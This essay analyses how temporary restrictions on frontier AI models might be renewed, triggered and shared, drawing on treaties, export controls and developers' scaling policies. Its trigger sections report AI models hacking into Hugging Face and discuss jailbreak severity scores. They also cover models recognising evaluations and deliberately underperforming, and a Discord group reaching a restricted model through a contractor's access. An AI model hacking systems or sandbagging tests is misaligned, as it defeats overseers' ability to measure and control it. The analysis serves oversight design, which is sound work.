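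Renewals can also encourage developers to be honest. A developer usually knows more about its model than the officials who regulate it. If the developer must come back for another decision in a few months, the officials can penalise it for having misled them. Gersen compares this with venture capital, where investors pay a new company in stages and can stop if it disappoints them.

An end date also makes a restriction easier to accept. Suppose a restriction costs a developer v every quarter, and the developer weights each quarter at 90% of the one before. A permanent restriction then costs v/(1 − 0.9), or 10v. One that ends after four quarters costs v(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 3.4v. The developer has much less reason to fight the shorter restriction if it believes the end date, but if it expects renewal every time, the two restrictions cost the same.

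### How uncertainty affects treaties

States make similar calculations. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) presents an influential theory of treaty duration. In its simplest version, two states choose between one agreement that lasts two periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. They learn how an agreement divides the gains only by living under it. The model includes a loss for renegotiating an agreement and another for breaking one.

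In the model, states gain more from renegotiating when they are more uncertain about the agreement's effects. They gain less when unrelated events have a larger influence on the outcome, because they then learn less from experience about the agreement itself.

A standard formula for Bayesian learning shows how the two results interact. Let A be the uncertainty about the agreement's own effects and N the noise from other events, both measured as variances. The parties should give what they observe a weight of A/(A + N). If A is 4 and N is 1, the weight is 0.8, and they learn a lot from one period. If N is 16 instead, the weight is 0.2, and they will still be mostly guessing when they renegotiate.

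The security firm CrowdStrike reported that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% in a year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). With attacks rising that fast, it would be hard to tell from their number whether a restriction had worked. Reviewers would learn more from direct measures, such as how many flaws the trusted partners have patched and whether a model outside the restriction can now find the same flaws.

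*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) tested the theory on a random sample of agreements. States used end dates more when uncertainty was high and when they were more averse to risk, and less when limiting an agreement's duration was burdensome. A later dataset contains 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, concluded between 1925 and 2004. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) reports that 60% of them dealt with highly uncertain conditions and more than half had a limited duration. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book by Koremenos, reports that over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a limited duration.

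These data are good evidence about what states choose, but weaker evidence that end dates make agreements work better. One useful case is the 1962 negotiation among coffee-exporting countries over export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. Both groups could accept an agreement with an end date. The parties kept cooperating through a series of agreements, changing the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

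The coffee agreements are a better guide for AI than the 2001 theory, in which states resolve their uncertainty once and can then make an agreement with no end date. Each model generation brings new uncertainty, so a renewal is unlikely to settle the terms for good.

End dates also seem to speed up the first negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without end dates took twice as long to negotiate. Some of this gap may be because states choose short agreements for easier subjects. But if end dates cause even part of it, including one would bring a new AI restriction into force sooner.

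### Renewal without review

A deadline cannot make anyone study the evidence. Gersen describes a tax credit for employers that Congress kept extending despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Congress has renewed other programmes by changing only the date. But in 1992 it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire.

Starting in 1976, about half of American states passed laws requiring regular reviews of government agencies, which would be terminated unless renewed. The reviews took up a lot of agencies' and legislators' time for uncertain benefits, and the states soon lost interest. Kysar (2011) argues more generally that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen's view that the quality of renewal debates varies widely fits the examples better, but Kysar's criticism is a good reason not to rely on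 an expiry date alone.

In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that states reopen investment treaties when they learn something new about the consequences of their commitments. A renewal date is therefore more useful if someone has to produce new evidence before it.

In 2012, the US Bureau of Industry and Security created the 0Y521 series, a temporary export control class for items that deserve control but fit no existing entry on the control list. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2020), an item stays in the class for one year by default. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg adds that an extension requires the US government to propose a control to the relevant multilateral group.

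On 6 January 2020, the Bureau used the class for AI software designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) extended the control by a year, and *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it by another, bringing its term from one year to three.

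The original term was probably too short for its purpose, although this looks like routine extension. A Wassenaar change typically takes 14 to 27 months to get from an informal vote to US law. Even if every ally had agreed immediately, the Bureau would have needed at least one extension to avoid a gap. A temporary restriction on an AI model should be able to achieve its purpose without a permanent control to follow it, because the permanent control would usually arrive too late.

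### Deadlines as leverage

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government or with each other. Congress gave it a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025. What followed is a warning about short renewals:

- Congress revived the law on 12 November 2025, after about six weeks, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).
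- It then missed the January deadline by a few days. The next renewal, signed on 3 February, ran to 30 September and also covered the earlier gap retroactively, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).
- In September, lawmakers used a temporary funding bill to move the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

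Hardly anyone in this dispute opposes the law itself. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants a simple extension, a House committee voted unanimously for a ten-year renewal, and 35 business groups asked for the same in November. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The amendment has little to do with sharing information about cyberattacks, but Paul can demand it because the law ends if he refuses to support renewal.

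The practical damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from taking part. He also wanted new AI definitions that would cover, for example, distillation attacks. A sunset clause is supposed to prompt such updates, but more than a year of deadlines had not produced them.

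Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was similarly set to lapse in 2026. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies without a warrant. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

Congress renewed Section 702 twice for short periods in the spring of 2026. In exchange for the second renewal, senators secured a promise to declassify a court opinion about the programme, Defense One (2026) reported. This was a reasonable use of leverage, since the opinion would help legislators decide whether to keep the power. But at the next deadline, Democrats withheld their votes after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses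 as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) notes that a dispute over election legislation also became involved. The power lapsed at midnight on 12 June.

Supporters of a rule can exploit a deadline too. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, which favours stricter privacy rules, accused supporters of Section 702 of exaggerating the danger of a lapse to get members of Congress to accept a bill without reforms.

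The surveillance continued after the lapse because the law allows collection until the programme's current annual court authorisation ends in March 2027. But Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that companies might challenge their orders in court and that collection could stop temporarily, according to News From The States.

This kind of run-off period is worth copying. If a trusted partner's access expires while it is fixing a flaw, a few more weeks would let it finish without extending the arrangement to new users or models. Retroactive renewal would help little after a gap in an access restriction. Congress could protect companies for information they had already shared, but nobody can recall model weights that a developer released during the gap.

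### Two nuclear treaties

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with the option of one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the full five years in early 2021, just before the treaty would have ended. They agreed quickly because both wanted the extension and neither had to renegotiate the terms.

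The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used their only extension, so keeping the binding limits would have required a new agreement. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and although President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, the governments did not turn the offer into a binding agreement in time. The end date did not cause the breakdown in relations, but it ended what remained of the treaty, as a sunset clause will whenever the parties have no usable way to renew.

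When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, some states without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them permanently before seeing how the treaty worked. The treaty took effect in 1970 and required a conference 25 years later to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties could make the decision, and the listed options did not include ending the treaty.

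Koremenos uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to illustrate how states learn from experience with an agreement. The parties reviewed it every few years, and some early fears, such as that it would obstruct European integration, proved groundless. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain commitments on disarmament, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East. They also gave up their best source of pressure, since the nuclear powers would never again need their votes to extend the treaty.

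The 1995 conference succeeded partly because failure to agree on a perfect text did not threaten the treaty. But 25 years is far too long to wait for a decision about a particular AI model. A term that long would suit the basic commitments of an AI agreement, such as keeping model weights secure, which do not become outdated with each release.

### How often to renew

Frequent renewals keep a rule up to date but give it more chances to lapse. If each renewal fails with probability p, independently of the others, a rule survives n renewals with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, a rule that needs quarterly renewal has a probability of about 0.66 of surviving a year's four renewals, compared with 0.90 for a rule that needs only one renewal a year.

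With a new model generation every two and a half months, the yearly rule is 4.8 generations old when the parties revise it, compared with 1.2 for the quarterly rule.

| Chance that each renewal fails | Yearly rule survives the year | Quarterly rule survives the year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 |

To match the yearly rule's 0.90, each quarterly renewal would need a failure rate of about 2.6%. A developer that renews its own programme could manage this easily, but Congress could not. It missed at least two of the first three deadlines for the information-sharing law and one of three for Section 702 in spring 2026, a failure rate of about 50%. Both laws are unusually troubled, so that rate is probably too pessimistic for renewals in general, but 10% may be optimistic for any renewal that needs the agreement of a divided legislature or every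 member of a coalition.

The calculation also assumes that renewal failures are independent and final. In practice, the senator who blocks one renewal will probably block the next, and Congress can revive a lapsed law, as it did within weeks for the information-sharing law.

For a restriction on one model, the number of renewals matters less than it appears from the table. If a cyber ability spreads in four to seven months, the restriction will rarely be worth renewing four times. A single six-month term needs no renewal, and two three-month terms need only one, so their survival rate is 0.90 even if p is 10%. Two terms are better if the parties expect to learn something important in the first three months, such as whether new safeguards work.

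### Four ways to end a restriction

A restriction can end on a fixed date unless the parties agree to extend it, but other designs are possible. The outcome if they fail to agree largely determines who has bargaining power, because a party content with that outcome can wait.

| Design | If nobody agrees on a change | Who gains bargaining power | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse by default | The restriction ends | Those who want wider access, and anyone who can block renewal | Information-sharing law |
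| Continuation by default | The restriction stays | Those who already have access, and officials who favour the restriction | Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995 |
| Automatic loosening by steps | Access widens on schedule | Those waiting for access | GPT-6 Astra's phased release, though without fixed dates |
| Expiry tied to the next model | The old terms end when the new model arrives | The developer, which controls the release date | The 30-day government review |

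Automatic expiry suits a restriction meant to give defenders a head start. Anyone who wants to extend the restriction must explain why defenders need more time. The danger is that a model only a few hundred organisations could use on Monday becomes available to everyone on Tuesday, whether or not its safeguards are ready.

Letting a restriction continue by default avoids a sudden expiry, but the trusted partners may come to value their advantage over competitors more than the security benefit. They would then have little reason to agree to wider access, and organisations without access would have nothing to offer them.

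Loosening a restriction in steps reduces what anyone can gain from obstruction. A schedule might admit more security firms after two months, other businesses after four and the public after six. Anyone who wants a delay must then win a pause at a particular step, and a dispute over one group of users does not threaten the whole arrangement. But the schedule depends on a forecast of when safeguards will be ready. If they are late, access still widens unless the parties have agreed on a way to stop it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept the decision to widen access for itself by promising to add users only when it was confident that it could manage misuse.

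A restriction that expires when the next model is released matches the pace of the technology better than one that expires on any fixed date, but it is open to manipulation. A developer could release a minor update under a new name to escape the old terms, or improve a model without renaming it to keep the old terms in force. If a rival's release also counts, the rival can end the restriction. The restriction therefore needs to define a new model by measured ability, and the new model needs temporary terms from the first day.

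Limits on hosted access can reasonably expire by default, because a developer can tighten them again afterwards. A ban on releasing weights should continue until someone decides to lift it.

### Thirty days for the government

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model, a small but useful example of expiry tied to each model. Less than two weeks before signing it, President Trump had declined to sign a draft that allowed up to 90 days because he was concerned about stifling innovation. Davis Wright Tremaine found that the shorter limit was the only substantive difference between the two texts.

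A 30-day limit fits the pace of releases much better than a 90-day one. Anthropic's models came about two and a half months apart, so a 90-day review of one could still have been running when the next was ready. A 30-day review takes up about two-fifths of that gap. A 90-day review would also have used up between 43% and 75% of the diffusion lag for cyber abilities.

The period ends even if officials have not approved the model. In principle this favours the developer, because officials lose leverage as day 30 approaches and must raise any concerns early. It also gives officials a reason to focus on the most serious risks.

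The 30-day limit is less strict in practice. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release to trusted partners, so officials who want more time can ask the developer to postpone that release. After the June ban, a developer may find it hard to refuse. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that officials might use the review to impose informal requirements or obtain concessions. The order also doesn't specify whether the 30 days start over if the developer changes the model during the review.

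The order has no expiry date, so the framework continues by default, although each review under it ends automatically. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start over the trusted partners. The order does not limit how long those partners may have a model before everyone else.

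## What should trigger a review, and who should decide?

The 30-day government review in Executive Order 14409 starts only after someone decides that a model is dangerous enough to need it. The order bases that decision on a classified test of cyber abilities. This is a capability trigger, a measured level of model ability that requires the parties to review or change the rules. Other possible triggers are the amount of computing used in training, a comparison with models people can already download, or an event such as a safeguard failure.

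### Training compute

The best-known compute trigger is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but the Act does not restrict who may use the model.

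Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas an ability may only become apparent afterwards. Poor performance on a test also cannot hide how much compute was used to train a model.

The weakness of a fixed compute limit is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assumes that compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold over the same period. If that period is a year, after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the original compute, or about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, to match a model that once needed 10^25. The new model would fall below the fixed limit. A company that started at the limit and tripled its compute each year would be at nine times the limit, perhaps with a model that was no longer remarkable. The US limits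 on computer exports had a similar problem.

The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect, much as it would under tacit acceptance. Excluding drafting, the process takes three to six months, or between one and two and a half of Anthropic's model generations.

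Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risks based on other criteria, such as how many people use it. The developer of a model above the limit can argue that its model does not pose such risks.

Developers can also get more ability without much more training compute, by training a small model on a stronger model's answers or letting a finished model work longer on each problem. A modest amount of further training may also change what a model can do, and the improved version of Mythos Preview kept the same name. Compute is therefore most useful as an early sign that a model needs testing, and is a poor basis for deciding who may use it.

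### Measured ability

The leading developers' frameworks mostly use measured ability as the trigger. OpenAI's has High and Critical levels. In its April 2025 version, a group of OpenAI staff assesses the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 framework also uses lower "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

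An alert threshold should be low enough to leave time for changing the rules. If an ability doubles every d months and changing the rules takes T months, the alert must come at a fraction 2^(−T/d) of the dangerous level. AISI's February estimate was that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer that needs one month to change its terms could set the alert at 86% of the dangerous level. A group of governments that needs six months would have to set it at 41%, and one that needs a year at 17%. Progress has since been faster than that estimate, so even these alerts would probably come too late.

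Tests of ability go out of date when the best models solve nearly every task, because the scores then no longer show how far a model is above the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it wanted.

The definitions change too. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or about one every five weeks. One of these revisions clarified that an ambiguous phrase in the February text meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Another changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

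Few governments could correct a faulty definition in five weeks. But a company that can fix its rules this fast can also weaken them when they become inconvenient. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the February rewrite, arguing that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, although many people thought they were binding.

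A developer can, deliberately or not, keep a model's score below an ability threshold by giving it too little time, poor tools or weak prompts. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That was reasonable in 2024 but is too slow for 2026, when six months covers more than two model generations.

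Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with separate analyses for models significantly more capable than those already covered. For an internal model, it has 30 days to produce the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. This is better than a fixed schedule alone, but the 30 days start only when the company itself makes that decision.

### Ability compared with what is freely available

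A relative trigger depends on how much a model adds to what people can already do without it. The short-lived US control on model weights worked this way, exempting any model weaker than the best open-weight one.

Any such trigger requires someone to keep testing the freely available models. The White House framework excludes open-weight models, and according to Axios it explicitly does not restrict them after release. But officials would still need to test them to know whether restricting a closed model achieves anything.

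The framework's own definition also includes a relative term. It covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, which means comparing them with the best models rather than with freely available ones. If officials read the term literally, a model could fall outside the framework as soon as a rival released a better one, even if no freely available model yet came close to either.

Relative triggers are risky because developers can each justify a release by pointing to the others' models. If three companies in turn release a model slightly more dangerous than the best one available, each adds little risk, but the total may be large. A developer could also raise the limit by releasing an open-weight model of its own.

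Anthropic's policy has some protection against this. If the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it.

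A relative measure is much more convincing as a reason to lift a restriction that no longer protects much than as the only reason to release a new model.

### Safeguard failures and other events

An incident can also trigger a review, such as a theft of weights, an attack that used the model or the discovery of a jailbreak. Incidents can expose problems that no test covered. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed that its models had done the same three times, as Forlini reported. A framework based only on test scores before release would not have called for a review after these incidents.

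Review triggers based on events stay current longer than those based on compute limits, because stolen weights are serious in any year. But events come late, sometimes after the harm. These triggers also depend on someone reporting the event, and a developer that expects a ban may prefer not to look very hard for problems. A competitor, meanwhile, could search for a trivial jailbreak and report it as an emergency.

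After the June ban, Anthropic proposed a scale that would score each jailbreak on four measures, with higher scores meaning more danger. Capability gain and breadth concern what an attacker gains, while "ease of weaponization" and "discoverability" concern how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

Anthropic also separates minor jailbreaks from more serious ones. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets past only this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic put the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 in the minor category, and by the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

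The June proposal has no rule for combining the four scores, and simply adding them could hide important differences. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3. A well-known trick that only reproduces what weaker models can do might score 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 2 for discoverability, totalling 5. A hard-to-find technique that gives experts a major new ability might score 3, 1, 1 and 0, also totalling 5. The second is clearly more worrying, so it would be better to require a minimum capability gain before the other scores count towards a restriction.

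Scores also need updating, because a technique becomes easier to find once someone publishes it, and its capability gain falls as other models catch up. The proposal specifies a response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. In those cases, it calls for starting to deploy protections as soon as the severity is confirmed. It does not specify a score at which a government should suspend access or who should settle a disagreement about the score, so it would not by itself have resolved the June dispute.

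| Trigger | What it measures | How it goes out of date | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Resources used to build the model | Better methods need less compute | Train on a stronger model's answers, or use more compute after training |
| Measured ability | Performance on chosen tasks | Models solve nearly all the tasks | Test weakly, or train to score just below the line |
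| Relative ability | What the model adds to available tools | The comparison needs constant testing | Release or point to another dangerous model |
| Event | A failure or harm that has occurred | Slowly, though severity scores change | Avoid reporting, or exaggerate a minor failure |

### Anthropic decides that it has crossed a line

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it can be to decide whether a trigger has been met. The threshold concerns the speed of AI development rather than access, but it sets a high standard for a developer's safeguards because faster research could bring every other danger sooner.

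A developer can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is faster.

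Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, so a year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling researchers' output might speed up progress by much less than this, for instance if they had to wait for computing power.

In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. The report had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

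In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

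METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after the report's coverage date of 15 July. With a new generation every two and a half months, about one and a half generations passed before the public learned that the threshold might have been crossed.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimated speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave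 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

These figures could support opposite decisions. If the trigger is a best estimate above two, 1.9 does not meet it. If the company must be nearly certain that the true figure is above two, the evidence falls further short. But if it must act whenever it cannot rule out a doubling, it should have acted by August. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" does not specify how confident the company must be. Opinions differed even within METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works there, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

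Anthropic made its decision in the middle of preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the share prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

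The day before that announcement, Anthropic published a system card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, stating that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast is sensible here. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a model was developed, so a company that waits for them will always respond late. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected the acceleration to happen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping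 other developers move faster.

Anthropic also had financial interests in the decision. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. These interests could push the decision in either direction. Faster progress may attract investors, but crossing a danger threshold may worry them, and a company can face lawsuits if it hides a risk. Either way, an outside body with access to the forecasts would be a more credible judge than Anthropic. Anthropic could also give that body its forecasts in advance, with dates, so that the body could later check their accuracy.

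Crossing the threshold did not automatically restrict access to any model. Anthropic had planned several measures for this point, including stronger security, extensive logs of its AI development and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, but it was still "evaluating the implications". A trigger is much more useful when the parties have agreed in advance what happens next and by when.

### A secret test and a single judge

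The government's cyber threshold is even harder for outsiders to check. Under the White House order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA lead work on a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, pointed out that the order doesn't specify how the government will determine which models qualify.

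The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to judge models against it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. A developer told that its model exceeds the threshold cannot show that the threshold is wrong, and the public cannot tell whether officials changed it to favour a particular company.

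The White House has kept both the benchmark and the rest of the framework secret, although the order classifies the benchmark and does not require the government to keep the rest confidential. The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, and Forlini found it unclear whether officials withheld the framework for national security, to avoid outside criticism or for some other reason. Anthropic, by contrast, gave a reason for its redactions.

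The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train models on published questions, and detailed hacking tasks might help attackers. But the government could still publish which kinds of ability count, how often the test is wrong, who makes the decision and how a developer can appeal, since little of this would help anyone cheat.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Independent organisations run these centres for government agencies. The centres already have secure facilities and relevant experience, and they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

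This would add expertise at a fairly low cost, but the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that relies on the department might be reluctant to contradict the NSA's director. Publishing at least a summary of any disagreement would give the assessors more influence. They should also do their work within the 30 days, because a later review would use up more of the defenders' head start.

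### How often a flag is right

Even an honest judge with a good test will make mistakes. Suppose that one new model in five is above the line, and that a test catches 90% of those models but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 100 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 above the line and 8 of the 80 below it. So 8 of the 26 flags, or about 31%, are wrong, even though the test is right 90% of the time.

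The chance that a flagged model is above the line is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of models above the line, s is the share of those models that the test flags, and f is the share of other models that it flags.

The share of flags that are correct rises from 32% when one tested model in 20 is above the line to 90% when half are. Companies with less advanced systems will probably be outside the White House framework, which should raise the share of dangerous models among those the government tests and make its flags more reliable.

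When a test is saturated, models on both sides of the line get high scores, so the test wrongly flags many more models below the line. Suppose f rises from 10% to 50%. The test then flags 58 models out of 100, and only 31% of those are above the line. Officials might then ignore the flags or restrict many harmless models.

Another problem is that a model might behave more cautiously, or deliberately perform worse, when it detects an evaluation. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If such behaviour reduces s from 90% to 60%, the test misses 8 dangerous models instead of 2.

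| Test, applied to 100 models | Models flagged | Flags that are correct | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 26 | 69% | 2 |
| Saturated test | 58 | 31% | 2 |
| Models recognise the test | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Both problems | 52 | 23% | 8 |

When models recognise the test, the number of missed models quadruples, but the share of flags that are correct falls only from 69% to 60%. A regulator that checks only whether its flags were justified could therefore overlook this increase, so it also needs to examine some of the models that passed.

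A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first. If a restriction requires both tests to flag a model, about 95% of the restricted models are above the line, but roughly 4 of the 20 dangerous models are missed. If either test is enough, almost no dangerous model is missed, but only 57% of flags are correct. It therefore makes sense to open a review when either test flags a model, because a review takes fairly little effort, and to require both flags before imposing a long restriction on hosted access. One flag should be enough to delay a release of weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

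But the second test adds little if a model can identify it as a test as easily as the first, or if both use the same saturated tasks. An outside assessor would do better to use different evidence, such as logs of how the developer's own staff use the model, because a model is less likely to treat real work as a test.

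## Who should be let in, and by what rule?

When a review ends in a restriction, someone must decide who may still use the model. Each organisation admitted adds defenders, and a wide membership makes the restriction easier to justify to everyone else. But each organisation is also another place where access can leak and, if members vote, another party that has to agree.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of partners. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider use the model during the restriction. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 200, roughly Glasswing's size after June, it is about 18%. If each partner's chance is 1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

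Glasswing had a leak. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that a group on Discord reached the restricted model by using a contractor's access and guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits. Because the partners had only hosted access, Anthropic could at least close that route.

A partner is worth admitting if the harm it would prevent, b, is greater than its chance of leaking, r, multiplied by the damage a leak would do, D. D includes only the damage that outsiders couldn't already do without the leak, so it shrinks as they gain similar abilities elsewhere. An organisation that was too risky to admit in April may therefore be worth admitting in August, even if nothing about it has changed.

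### Starting with the most committed

International organisations usually grow over time. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that this growth can be a strategy. States that want close cooperation may do better to admit others in sequence, according to each newcomer's preferences, than to start with everyone.

The order in which states join affects how strict the rule is. In a simplified example, five states want rules with a strictness of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 3 on a ten-point scale. If all five write the rule by consensus, the state that wants 3 can hold it close to 3. If the three strictest states write it alone, the result will be about 7. The other two can join later only on those terms, and they cannot loosen the rule afterwards because any founder can block the change.

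For this to work, the founders must be able to tell how committed an applicant is, and outsiders must eventually gain more by joining than by staying out. The founders' rule must also last, which is difficult for AI because each model generation reopens the terms. The state that wanted 3 would get a new chance to bargain every two and a half months, now with a veto. Its veto would be strongest if the old rule lapsed whenever the members failed to agree.

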